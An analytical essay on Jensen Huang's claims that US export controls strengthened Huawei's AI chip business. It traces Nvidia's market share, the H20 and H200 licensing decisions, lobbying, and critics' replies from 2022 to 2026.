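# Jensen Huang and Nvidia on whether Huawei can match Nvidia in AI chips

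## The two companies, the export rules and Huang's first warnings, 2022 to 2024

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose processors train and run most of the world's large AI models. Since 2023 he has described Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, as a formidable rival in AI chips. US export controls forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries, or require a government licence for the sale. In May 2025 Huang called the controls on AI chips "a failure" (Fortune, 2025), and he argues that they help Huawei catch up. Critics treat this argument as self-serving because Nvidia loses business under the controls.

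People who argue over whether Huawei can match Nvidia often mean different things by "match". Some mean the quality of a single chip: how much arithmetic it does per second, how fast its memory is, and how well software runs on it. Others mean total compute, the number of chips a company makes multiplied by the performance of each. Total compute matters a great deal for training large models, because engineers can partly make up for weaker chips by wiring more of them together, though this takes more electricity and effort. Still others mean sales inside China, where Huawei's market share can rise without its chips improving if the US government keeps Nvidia's good chips out.

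### Chips, memory and software

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train and run AI models. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Few of these multiplications depend on each other's results, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at once. Nvidia's AI chips grew out of its graphics processors (GPUs) for video games, which need the same kind of parallel arithmetic. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip.

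Memory is the other constraint. A chip has to fetch the numbers that make up a model from memory again and again, and if they arrive too slowly, its arithmetic units sit idle. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers right beside the processor to give the data a much wider path. Huawei's Ascend 910B, its main AI chip in early 2024, has HBM too, as TechNode (2024) noted. Nvidia buys its memory from Micron, which is American, and from SK Hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean. Chinese companies make HBM only in small quantities, which limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish, however good its designs are.

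Nvidia designs its chips and pays contract manufacturers, above all TSMC of Taiwan, to make them. It also supplies CUDA, the programming software that it introduced in 2006 and that most AI developers use. In its annual report for the year to January 2024, Nvidia (2024) counted 4.7 million developers using CUDA and its other tools, up from 3.8 million a year earlier. More than half of its engineers worked on software. Developers who move to another company's chip have to rewrite or retest code that already works, which discourages them from switching. The Wire China's *The AI Lockout* (2023) likened the arrangement to a "walled garden", and cited an estimate by the Taiwanese brokerage Fubon Securities that 95% of China's large data centres ran on Nvidia chips.

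Huawei also designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, but it cannot use the same suppliers. The US has restricted its access to technology since 2019 on national security grounds (Benzinga, *Nvidia Faces New AI Chip Challenge As Huawei Gains Ground In China*). In 2020 Washington extended the licence requirement to foreign companies that use American technology to make chips for Huawei, and Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier. It now relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon.

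Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend. The company launched its first Ascend chip for training in 2019, three years before the US limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China. The simplest version of Huang's argument, that these limits led Huawei to start building a substitute, therefore cannot be right, though the limits could still have brought Huawei customers. The sanctions on Huawei itself gave it another reason to build its own chips.

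### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that new US licensing demands put $400 million of expected quarterly sales to China at risk (Fortune, 2023). The demands covered its two best AI chips, the A100 and the newer H100. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department published much broader rules limiting the sale to China of both advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Under the equipment rules, a supplier needed a licence to send controlled tools to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips (for processors, roughly the 14- and 16-nanometre generations or better), and the department would refuse by default if the factory's owner was Chinese. Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the essential machines, adopted their own equipment controls in early 2023.

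Huang objects to the controls on chips. Those controls help Huawei by removing a competitor and leaving Chinese buyers looking for another supplier, but the equipment controls hurt it by limiting how many chips SMIC can make for those buyers. Someone can therefore accept that the chip controls sent customers to Huawei and still expect Huawei to have too few chips to sell them.

The 2022 rules applied to a chip only if it exceeded both of two thresholds, one for peak performance and one for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links but nearly all of the processing power that matters for AI, and sold them legally in China. Chips were still scarce there by American standards. Yin Qi, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Megvii, estimated in early 2023 that China had about 40,000 A100s.

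The Biden administration closed the gap in October 2023. The new thresholds no longer exempted chips with slow links, and they covered the A800, the H800 and even the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The rules also applied to buyers outside China whose parent company was headquartered in China, which mattered because Chinese technology companies have large operations in places such as Singapore. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirements for its main data-centre chips applied immediately. Nvidia reported that by the following February it had received no licences to ship the restricted products to China.

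So Nvidia designed another set of chips for China, the most important of which was the H20. It has far less processing power than the H100 but keeps fast and plentiful HBM, which makes it better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2023), Nvidia told Chinese customers not to expect its new China chip until the first quarter of 2024.

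Fortune (2024) reported that by then Alibaba and Tencent were shifting some orders from Nvidia to Huawei and other Chinese companies. Buyers feared that Washington would tighten the rules again, and they doubted that Nvidia's weakened chips still performed much better than local ones. This is probably the best early evidence for Huang's view, because both motives came from the controls and neither required Huawei's chips to have improved.

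### What Huang said in 2023

Huang was making the argument before the second round of rules. *Nvidia surges past $900B market value after forecast surprise* (Gordon, 2023) summarised a May 2023 interview with the *Financial Times* in which he complained that the controls left Nvidia working with "our hands tied behind our back". He said that if China could not buy chips from the US, "they'll just build it themselves", and warned of "enormous damage to American companies" if the trade stopped. The *South China Morning Post* quoted him from the same interview as saying that Chinese companies had already begun building chips to rival Nvidia's, and that Nvidia had no contingency for losing the Chinese market. Days later, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, Huang told reporters not to underrate China's ability to catch up. According to the *South China Morning Post*, he said the country was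 putting "massive" resources into its own chips and Nvidia would have to "run very fast".

This contains two predictions, one about China and one about American companies, and they fared differently. Huang told the *Financial Times* that without Chinese demand "no one is going to need American fabs; we will be swimming in fabs". (Fabs are chip factories; the US had just committed $52 billion in subsidies to its chip industry.) That did not happen in the following year. In January 2024 Huang had dinner in Taipei with TSMC's leadership to discuss a shortage of AI chips, according to *Nvidia billionaire Jensen Huang dines with TSMC execs in Taiwan* (Lee, 2024).

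The sales figures support the same conclusion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 409% on the year to $18.4 billion in the quarter to January 2024, according to Laura He's CNN report, *Nvidia names Huawei a top competitor in major areas including AI chips*. China supplied only a "mid-single-digit percentage" of that. Its share had been as high as 25% in earlier quarters, according to Fortune's *Nvidia just indicated perhaps its biggest competitor in China* (2024). Five per cent of $18.4 billion is about $0.9 billion, and 25% would have been $4.6 billion, so on paper Nvidia lost about $3.7 billion in sales that quarter. But customers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia and TSMC could deliver, so Nvidia could probably use much of the capacity meant for China to supply them. Huang's forecast that China would build its own chips was more accurate, though he had a strong reason to make it because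 Nvidia was losing Chinese sales.

On 6 December 2023, Huang told reporters in Singapore that Nvidia had "very formidable" competitors in AI chips, a remark that later accounts tend to quote. Bloomberg, in *Nvidia Sees Huawei as Formidable AI Chipmaking Rival, CEO Says* (2023), listed them as Huawei, Intel and a growing group of start-ups, though its headline mentioned only Huawei. "We have a lot of competitors, in China and outside China," Huang said. In the Reuters version that Malay Mail ran, he applied "formidable" to Huawei directly. Neither account reports him comparing an Ascend chip with one of Nvidia's. Intel sold few AI chips at the time, so its inclusion suggests that he was using the word loosely.

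Huang had reasons to be polite about rivals. Nvidia then held more than 90% of China's AI chip market, and competition regulators in Europe and China were asking about its GPU sales, so it did the company no harm to point to competitors. Nvidia also had sales in China to consider. Huang told the reporters in Singapore that China had historically brought in about 20% of Nvidia's sales. A 2023 University of Iowa investment fund report puts the figure at 21.4%, including Hong Kong. Four days before Huang's remarks, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo had said of Nvidia's best chips, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period." Huang promised to follow the rules "perfectly" and to bring out new products for China that complied with them.

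But in August 2023 Huawei had surprised Washington by releasing the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made in China, after four years of US restrictions. The phone showed that Huawei and SMIC could produce a fairly modern chip without TSMC. It was weaker evidence about AI chips, which are several times larger than phone processors. A larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, and fewer fit on each silicon wafer. A factory that can make enough processors for a successful phone may still struggle to make enough AI chips to provide the total computing power required.

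### Huawei in Nvidia's annual report

Eleven weeks after Singapore, Nvidia named Huawei as a competitor in its annual report of February 2024. The report lists current competitors in five categories, and Huawei appears in four: AI chips such as GPUs, cloud companies that design their own hardware, central processors based on Arm designs, and networking products. Huawei is not listed in the fifth category, systems-on-chip, which go into cars, servers and gaming devices. A year earlier, Nvidia had named Alibaba and Baidu among its competitors but not Huawei.

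Chinese state media reported that Nvidia had called Huawei its "biggest competitor", a claim that Radio Free Asia's *Did NVIDIA describe Huawei as its ‘biggest competitor’?* rated misleading. Nvidia had listed its competitors alphabetically rather than by rank, with Huawei between AMD and Intel in the AI chip category.

The listing still carries more weight than the remark in Singapore because it appears in a Form 10-K, the annual report that US law requires listed companies to file with the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors who trade in reliance on a false statement in the report can sue, and the SEC can bring its own case. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify the report, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. A comment to reporters is neither filed nor certified. Securities fraud law can still apply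 if the speaker knowingly misleads investors about something important, but "formidable" is a vague opinion, and a lawsuit over it would fail.

The same law gives companies a reason to name too many competitors, because leaving out a real one invites a lawsuit and including a minor one carries no penalty. The filing is therefore good evidence that Nvidia's management regarded Huawei as a competitor by early 2024, but poor evidence of how strong a competitor it was. Huawei appeared to be behind, since a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder described the Ascend 910B as the main rival to the A100, which Nvidia had launched more than three years before and had since replaced with the H100.

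Nvidia also included a milder form of Huang's argument in the report's section on risks. It told investors that the licensing requirements may "encourage customers in China to pursue alternatives to our products", including chips from Chinese suppliers, and that export controls may increase investment in foreign competitors. Nvidia presented these as possible harms to its own business and did not claim in that section that the controls also harmed the United States.

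In February 2025, Nvidia again named Huawei as a competitor in four of the five categories, according to Newsio's *Nvidia warns of growing competition from China’s Huawei, despite U.S. sanctions* (2025), a reprint of a CNBC report. Huang's comment to CNBC was mild: "There's a fair amount of competition in China."

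## Why Huang called export controls a failure, January to May 2025

Six weeks before that comment, on 13 January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration had published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers of access to American AI chips. As the law firm Steptoe summarises it, low-risk countries could buy more or less freely, embargoed countries could buy practically nothing, and everyone else could buy up to a set limit. Fortune (2025) noted that the limits applied to close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel because the aim was to stop China from getting chips through third countries. Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule, according to BIS (2025), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls.

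The rule changed little for sales to China, which rules from 2022 and 2023 already restricted, but it threatened Nvidia's business nearly everywhere else. The company attacked it at once. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, called it "misguided" and a "sweeping overreach". In its statement, issued a week before Trump was due back in office, Nvidia also credited his first administration with laying the foundation for America's success in AI.

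Before Trump dropped the diffusion rule in May, he tightened the controls on China. On 9 April the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which Nvidia had sold in China for over a year. The requirement allowed no grace period for existing stock, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the transcript of a call with investors on 28 May, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. Huang calls the requirement a ban, and in practice sales stopped.

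Huang was therefore complaining about both a Trump decision on China, which had already deprived Nvidia of a product, and a Biden rule for the rest of the world, which companies did not yet have to follow.

On 30 April, at the Hill and Valley Forum, a technology conference at the US Capitol, Huang said he wanted the administration to change the rules on exporting AI technology to the rest of the world, Fortune (2025) reported. He also told reporters that China was "not behind" in AI, then that it might be "right behind", and called Huawei "one of the most formidable technology companies in the world", according to Cove's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*. He was praising the company and did not name a chip. A week later he said that American firms would suffer a "tremendous loss" if they could not sell into a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion, according to Lim's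 *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang warns of a ‘tremendous loss’* (2025).

### What Huang called a failure at Computex

Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) is a partial transcript of Huang's question-and-answer session with journalists at Computex in Taipei on 21 May. Huang brought up the H20 himself at the end of an answer about other chip companies, then talked about the size of the Chinese market and the number of AI researchers there. After an exchange in Mandarin with the journalist, he said he was "not upset at the policy" but thought it was wrong. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that Chinese researchers without enough Nvidia chips would use "the second best". He concluded that "all in all, the export control was a failure", referring to the controls on China.

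Later, in reply to other journalists, Huang called Trump's decision to drop the diffusion rule "a great reversal of a wrong policy". He said the rule's assumptions had proved "fundamentally flawed", above all the assumption that only the United States could supply AI.

Several news reports conflated Huang's criticism of the diffusion rule with his criticism of the China controls. The Reuters story in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) described his comments as "levelled at" the diffusion rule, and joined the "failure" and "flawed" quotations in a single sentence. BBC's *Nvidia boss calls US chip policy a 'failure'* (2025) also set the "flawed" remark among his complaints about the China controls. Huang was calling the China controls a failure, and Trump had kept those and, six weeks earlier, tightened them. A reader of either report could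 easily think he meant the diffusion rule, a Biden policy that Trump had already dropped. Huang also measured the damage from the start of Biden's term, which made it easier to miss that he was criticising controls Trump had kept.

Two days earlier, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), Ben Thompson suggested to Huang that the US was halfway to a sensible policy now that the diffusion rule was gone. Huang replied that staying out of China was "about 90%" of the problem.

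### How the controls are supposed to help Huawei

Huang said at Computex that Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips keep building AI with chips "from the startups, from Huawei, and others". Those chips are worse, but a data centre, unlike a phone, can make up for that by using more of them, and China has plenty of cheap power and land.

Under the controls, money that would have gone to Nvidia goes to its Chinese competitors, who can spend it on engineers and the next chip. Huang did not state this explicitly in Taipei, but he said the controls gave local companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster, and that those companies "would love for us to never go back to China".

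Huang also said that half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that he wants them to build on Nvidia's technology, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its models. He called DeepSeek's work "a gift to us" because a model written and tuned for Nvidia chips runs well on Nvidia chips everywhere. If Chinese developers have only Ascend chips to work with, Huawei gets that benefit instead.

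In the Stratechery interview, Huang also said that half of the world's AI researchers are *Chinese*, and mentioned the many researchers from China who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Those people can use Nvidia's chips regardless of US export controls on China, so one half may be too high a figure for this step of his argument, which concerns only researchers living in China.

The last step in Huang's argument is export. At Computex he only hinted at it, saying that if America held back its technology "somebody else is more than happy to provide it". He explained more fully to Thompson that if Nvidia is absent while China builds its own platform and other countries choose their AI systems, Chinese technology "will diffuse all around the world". More users attract more developers, whose work makes the platform more useful and brings in more users. Nvidia grew this way with CUDA, and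 Huang fears that Huawei could do the same.

### The earnings call and the H200 comparison

Huang made this argument to investors on the 28 May earnings call. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from US competition only strengthens them abroad", he said, adding that the platform that wins China "is positioned to lead globally". He also said that US policy rested on the assumption that China cannot make AI chips, which was "clearly wrong". That is an odd description of the policy, because Washington would have had little reason to restrict chipmaking machines in 2022 if officials had thought that China could not make AI chips.

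Huang didn't name a president when he attacked the H20 decision, but he thanked Trump by name for dropping the diffusion rule. Sternlicht (2025) noted in *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* that Huang praised Trump's "bold vision" within minutes of the criticism.

The same day, Huang finally compared Huawei with a particular Nvidia product, telling Bloomberg Television that Huawei's technology was "probably comparable to an H200", "based on our best understanding at the moment" (quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO says Huawei's new CloudMatrix AI cluster competes with Grace Blackwell*). He added that CloudMatrix, Huawei's system for linking many Ascend chips together, scaled up further than Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's newest. The H200 had been Nvidia's best chip until a few months before, so heise's *Nvidia boss* concluded that Huawei would be just one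 generation behind. King and Ludlow, in *Nvidia CEO warns that Chinese AI rivals are now ‘formidable’*, report that Huang also said Chinese companies were "doubling, quadrupling capabilities every year" and making many more chips.

Huang gave no measurements, and he was less bullish when someone else cited some. In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that Huawei's 910C had only a half to a third of the H200's arithmetic speed, memory or bandwidth. Huang replied, "They use twice as many," and did not dispute the figures.

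### From 95% to 50%

Huang's main evidence was his own estimate of how far Nvidia's share of the China market had fallen, which later accounts often repeat as fact. He did not say whether he measured share by chips sold or by revenue. The difference matters because he also said Nvidia had to sell weaker chips in China at lower prices, which would have reduced its share of revenue even if no customer had left.

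His starting point, January 2021, is also more than a year and a half before the first licensing demands on Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia still held more than 90% of the market in late 2023. If that and Huang's 50% are both roughly right, nearly all of the fall came after the rules of October 2023, which is when one would expect it if the controls were the cause. (By October 2025 he was describing a fall from 95% to zero, as Fortune (2025) reported.)

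So Nvidia probably did lose a large part of the Chinese market because of the controls, even though its sales there were growing. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s between late January and 9 April 2025, about five times what its data-centre business had earned in China in the whole quarter to January 2024. Its share fell because the market grew faster than its sales.

The fall also doesn't show that Huawei's chips had caught up, since Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best products. Huang concedes this with his phrase "the second best". He argues that a buyer with enough land and electricity does not need the best chip. This is fair as engineering, up to a point, but a customer who needs two or three Ascends to replace one H200 needs Huawei to make two or three times as many chips, however cheap the electricity is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO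 Jensen Huang*, objects that China's capacity to produce "even much worse chips is severely limited", whereas Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions".

### What China would have done anyway

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls, so the claim that they strengthened Huawei is hard to test. China would have worked on its own chips anyway. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made them a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huang does not really deny this. When Thompson asked him whether the restrictions had spurred Chinese AI work, he said there was "no question" that they had, but also that he had "fully expected China to be there every step of the way". At Computex he used the word "accelerate", but he has never said how large the effect was.

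The strongest part of Huang's case, which seems right, is that Chinese companies turned to Huawei because they could no longer rely on getting Nvidia chips. A government can pay for chip factories and research, but it is much harder to get private companies to buy a worse product that they would have to rewrite their software for. From 2019 to 2023, Huawei had its own training chip and state support, yet Nvidia kept more than 90% of the market. Then the supply of Nvidia chips became unreliable. Huang told Bloomberg that nobody could blame Tencent and other big buyers for switching to Huawei once they could no longer depend on American suppliers.

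It is less certain that selling to China would have kept those customers for good. Patel cited Tesla and Apple, which sold excellent cars and phones in China for years, yet Chinese rivals came to dominate both markets. Huang answered that programmers, unlike drivers, cannot change brands overnight, and cited the x86 and Arm processor designs, which survive because so much software depends on them. Earlier, Patel had pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and Huang had said that "a lot of work has to go into it".

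Huang's argument is coherent, though it seems contradictory at first. If CUDA is so hard to leave, Chinese developers should stay with it despite the controls, and if it is easy to leave, selling them more chips will not keep them. Huang's answer is that people who cannot get Nvidia chips will "take the only choice you have". They switch because they must, however hard that is, and then have little reason to switch back, so the damage to Nvidia could outlast the controls.

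Huang's claim that Huawei would export its chips was the least supported part of his argument in May 2025. He gave no example of a foreign customer choosing Ascend over Nvidia, and if Huawei was short of chips at home, it would have had few to sell abroad. When the US administration dropped the diffusion rule, it also made exports harder by warning companies that using Ascend chips could break US export law. Beijing protested the warning. A year later, Huang said that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

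### What the controls were for

In 2022 a Commerce Department spokesperson said the aim of the controls was to "keep advanced technologies out of the wrong hands" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). Vaid (2025), in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'*, describes worries that China would use the chips for its military and threaten America's lead in AI. Since the controls were not meant to protect Nvidia's sales, the test is how much computing power China has compared with what it would have had without them. Nvidia would lose sales under a working control, so those losses count against the controls only if Chinese suppliers filled the whole gap.

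Huang claims that the export controls more or less failed. At Computex, he said that Nvidia gave up a lot of revenue "and nothing changed", because "AI researchers are still doing AI research in China". But the controls could slow those researchers down a great deal without stopping them. Patel cited Chinese AI founders who say a shortage of computing power is holding them back, and he estimates that China can produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Noah Smith (2026) also argues in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that the controls are slowing Chinese AI.

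The first of Huang's two answers is that China already has enough computing power, since it can link older chips together and its researchers are good at writing algorithms that need less computing. That would make the controls pointless even if they reduce China's total. But this argument is hard to reconcile with his remark, in the same conversation with Patel, that the United States has "100x more" computing power than anywhere else and ought to stay ahead, since more computing power would presumably help China too.

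In his other, better answer, Huang argues that even if the controls limit China's computing power for a few years, they will hurt the United States later, when Huawei has a protected home market, its own software and the scale to compete abroad. Patel thought those few years might be critical, because the country that first builds AI models capable of serious cyberattacks can use the time to repair its own software. Nvidia's lost market share is not evidence for either view over the other, since both men expect the controls to reduce its sales in China.

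## Nvidia's campaign to sell the H20 and H200, and the charge of self-interest

On 12 June 2025 Huang told CNN that Nvidia's forecasts would exclude China from then on, and that a trade deal reopening the market would be "a great bonus", as Rogelberg reported in *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts* (2025). Nvidia was already lobbying to reopen the market. By January 2026 the Trump administration had agreed to let it sell the H20 in China again, and then the much stronger H200.

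### What Nvidia stood to lose

Nvidia has published two figures for its China revenue in the year to January 2025, the last full year before the H20 ban. The first, based on customers' billing addresses, was $17.1 billion, or 13.1% of total revenue, according to Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site. Nvidia later switched to counting by the location of customers' headquarters, and its *Segment Information*, a note in the February 2026 annual report, gives $25.0 billion, or 19%, for the same year. Both figures include products other than AI chips, such as gaming cards. In the year to January 2026, the headquarters figure fell to $19.7 billion while sales elsewhere grew rapidly, so China's share of revenue fell to 9%.

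In the quarter of the ban, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) told investors in May that it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter. The separate $4.5 billion charge covered chips already made and supplies already ordered that Nvidia no longer expected to sell. The company first estimated the charge at $5.5 billion but was able to reuse some of the materials. Nvidia (2025) reported in August that it had sold about $650 million of H20s outside China and recovered $180 million of the charge.

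On the August earnings call, Huang estimated that China could offer Nvidia $50 billion in a year "if we were able to address it with competitive products", according to Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*. The H20 business, at $8 billion a quarter, would have brought in about $32 billion a year, so Nvidia would probably have needed permission to sell something better than the H20 to reach $50 billion.

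### The H20 reversal

Nvidia did little lobbying before 2025. According to Legis1, which tracks lobbying disclosures, it spent $3.46 million on its own lobbyists in the first nine months of that year, out of $5.31 million since 2015. Quiver Quantitative, another tracker, recorded $1.44 million more in the last quarter, bringing the 2025 total to $4.9 million, or about twelve minutes of Nvidia's revenue. Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* gives a similar total of "almost $5 million", nearly eight times the 2024 figure. Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025.

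Nvidia's most effective lobbyist was probably Huang, whose time is not counted in those totals. He met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. It is hard to say how much Huang influenced that decision, because the administration was also negotiating a trade truce with China and presented the H20 as part of it. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, had warned in June that the US had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China would keep pushing.

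Lawmakers from both parties objected. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that banning the H20 had been the right decision. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, pressed Huang directly. On 28 July twenty security experts and former officials, among them Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked Lutnick to reverse course. They argued that the H20 was not outdated. It runs trained models well, and the newest "reasoning" models get much of their ability from extra computation while they run.

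Trump then asked for a share of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China. In August he said that he had wanted 20% and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. The government granted some licences that month, but it had not written the 15% into a regulation by the time of Nvidia's August results. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said only that the government had expressed an "expectation". The company warned investors that any such payment could lead to lawsuits and help competitors who did not have to pay. The legal risk was real, because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

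By then Beijing was the bigger obstacle. Gordon cites reports by Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* that Chinese officials were urging companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Officials questioned whether the chips contained back doors, after American politicians had discussed adding tracking and shut-off features to them. Nvidia strongly denied that they did. In September China's competition regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia. According to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Nvidia's annual report, one of the regulator's complaints was that the company had sold degraded products to Chinese customers to comply with the US controls.

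Kress had said that H20 sales might reach $5 billion in the autumn quarter if the politics improved. The licences brought in about $60 million in total, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of the February 2026 annual report. A 15% share of that would be about $9 million.

### The H200 approval

Nvidia spent the autumn fighting the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made American chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before foreign ones. Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, was also lobbying on the bill, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

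On 3 December 2025 Huang was in Washington to see Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that Nvidia wanted to balance national security against the ability to "compete around the world", according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press story. He also said China would no longer accept degraded chips. Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defence bill, and on 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government got 25%. The offer excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

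The Commerce Department turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026. It would review export applications case by case rather than presuming they should be denied. The exporter had to show that American buyers had enough supply, and could ship to China no more than half the volume of a given chip that it sold in the United States. Buyers had to pass security checks, and the chips had to be inspected in the United States before going on to China. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they enter the United States as imports, and the government collects its 25% as a tariff, which is probably easier to defend in court than a share of export revenue.

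The H200 does six to seven times as much arithmetic per second as the H20, so allowing its sale was a much larger concession than the one in July.

### The dependence argument and its critics

Huang praised Huawei throughout the campaign. In June 2025 he told CNBC that Nvidia was a generation ahead, but that if the United States stayed out, Huawei "has got China covered". In November Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Warns It Would Be "Foolish" to Underestimate Huawei's Rapid* (2025) quoted him saying it would be "foolish to underestimate" competitors like Huawei, which had mastered 5G and could make excellent smartphones. Earlier in the same answer, he had said Nvidia was "miles ahead of its competitors".

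The argument for selling the chips anyway is that China would come to rely on American technology. Huang argued on the August call that Nvidia should "help make the American tech stack the global standard", meaning the chips and software that AI models run on. He pointed out that many of the best open-source models come from China, so the argument he had made at Computex about DeepSeek now applied to several Chinese companies.

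Lutnick said more bluntly on CNBC in July that America should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", while withholding the three best chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that H20 sales would deny Huawei a huge home market that it could use to grow and compete abroad.

In late 2026 Louis-Vincent Gave, co-founder of the research firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to that of a drug dealer, who gains power over customers by getting them hooked, according to AsiaOne. That power is the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on the threat to cut off the supply, and customers who know this will look for another supplier. Washington had already cut off the supply without notice in April 2025. That July, Huang told CNN that China's military would not build on American chips because "they simply can't rely on it". He was trying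 to reassure Americans about military use, but a Chinese cloud company could draw the same conclusion. Lutnick made the problem worse by announcing the strategy on television. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, which contributed to the pressure on companies not to buy the H20.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known reply. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, dates Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* to 26 January 2026. In it, Amodei wrote that the Chinese "are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another", that this will take them many years, and that American chips would give them "a big boost during that time". Six days earlier, at Davos, he had called the H200 decision "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to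 North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

The first part of Amodei's reply is hard to dispute, and Huang has said similar things about China's intentions. But even if a country is determined to build its own chips, its speed can depend on how many customers its chipmakers have. Amodei's conclusion follows only if Nvidia's sales would help Chinese AI companies in the meantime more than they would slow Huawei down. He may well be right about that, since Beijing can give Huawei money and order companies to buy from it, as it was starting to do in August 2025.

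Amodei has interests of his own. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, who would benefit from more Nvidia chips, and it lobbies on export controls. By mid-2026 it and OpenAI were spending more on lobbying than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. But Nvidia also sells chips to Anthropic and is one of its investors. In November 2025, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. Amodei therefore took some risk by publicly attacking Nvidia's business two months later.

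### How much self-interest should count

Huang would have reason to say that sales to China are good for America whether or not it was true, so his word is weak evidence, especially for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how good Huawei's chips are "based on our best understanding". But his motive doesn't show that his argument is wrong. Both points also apply to Amodei.

Huang's large shareholding gives him a much stronger reason to want the Chinese market back than his pay does. Almost all of his target pay depends on performance, but the revenue goal for his top bonus fell automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion after the H20 ban, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reports $215.9 Billion in FY 2026 Revenue*. Nvidia beat even the old goal with almost no H20 sales after April.

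Nvidia answers the charge by saying that its interests and the country's coincide. Kress said that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy". Huang accepts that security requires some limits, and wrote to lawmakers in December 2026 that within those limits "America is stronger when US companies compete — and win". The interests do coincide on jobs and tax revenue, but that doesn't address Pottinger's and Amodei's worry about what China does with the chips.

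A better test is whether Nvidia told investors the same things it told Washington, because its incentives with the two audiences are opposite. A strong Huawei helps the case for looser export controls but is bad news for shareholders, so a claim that Nvidia makes to both deserves more trust. The comparison is limited because Huang's meetings with Trump and the senators were private, and lobbying disclosures list bills but not the arguments made about them.

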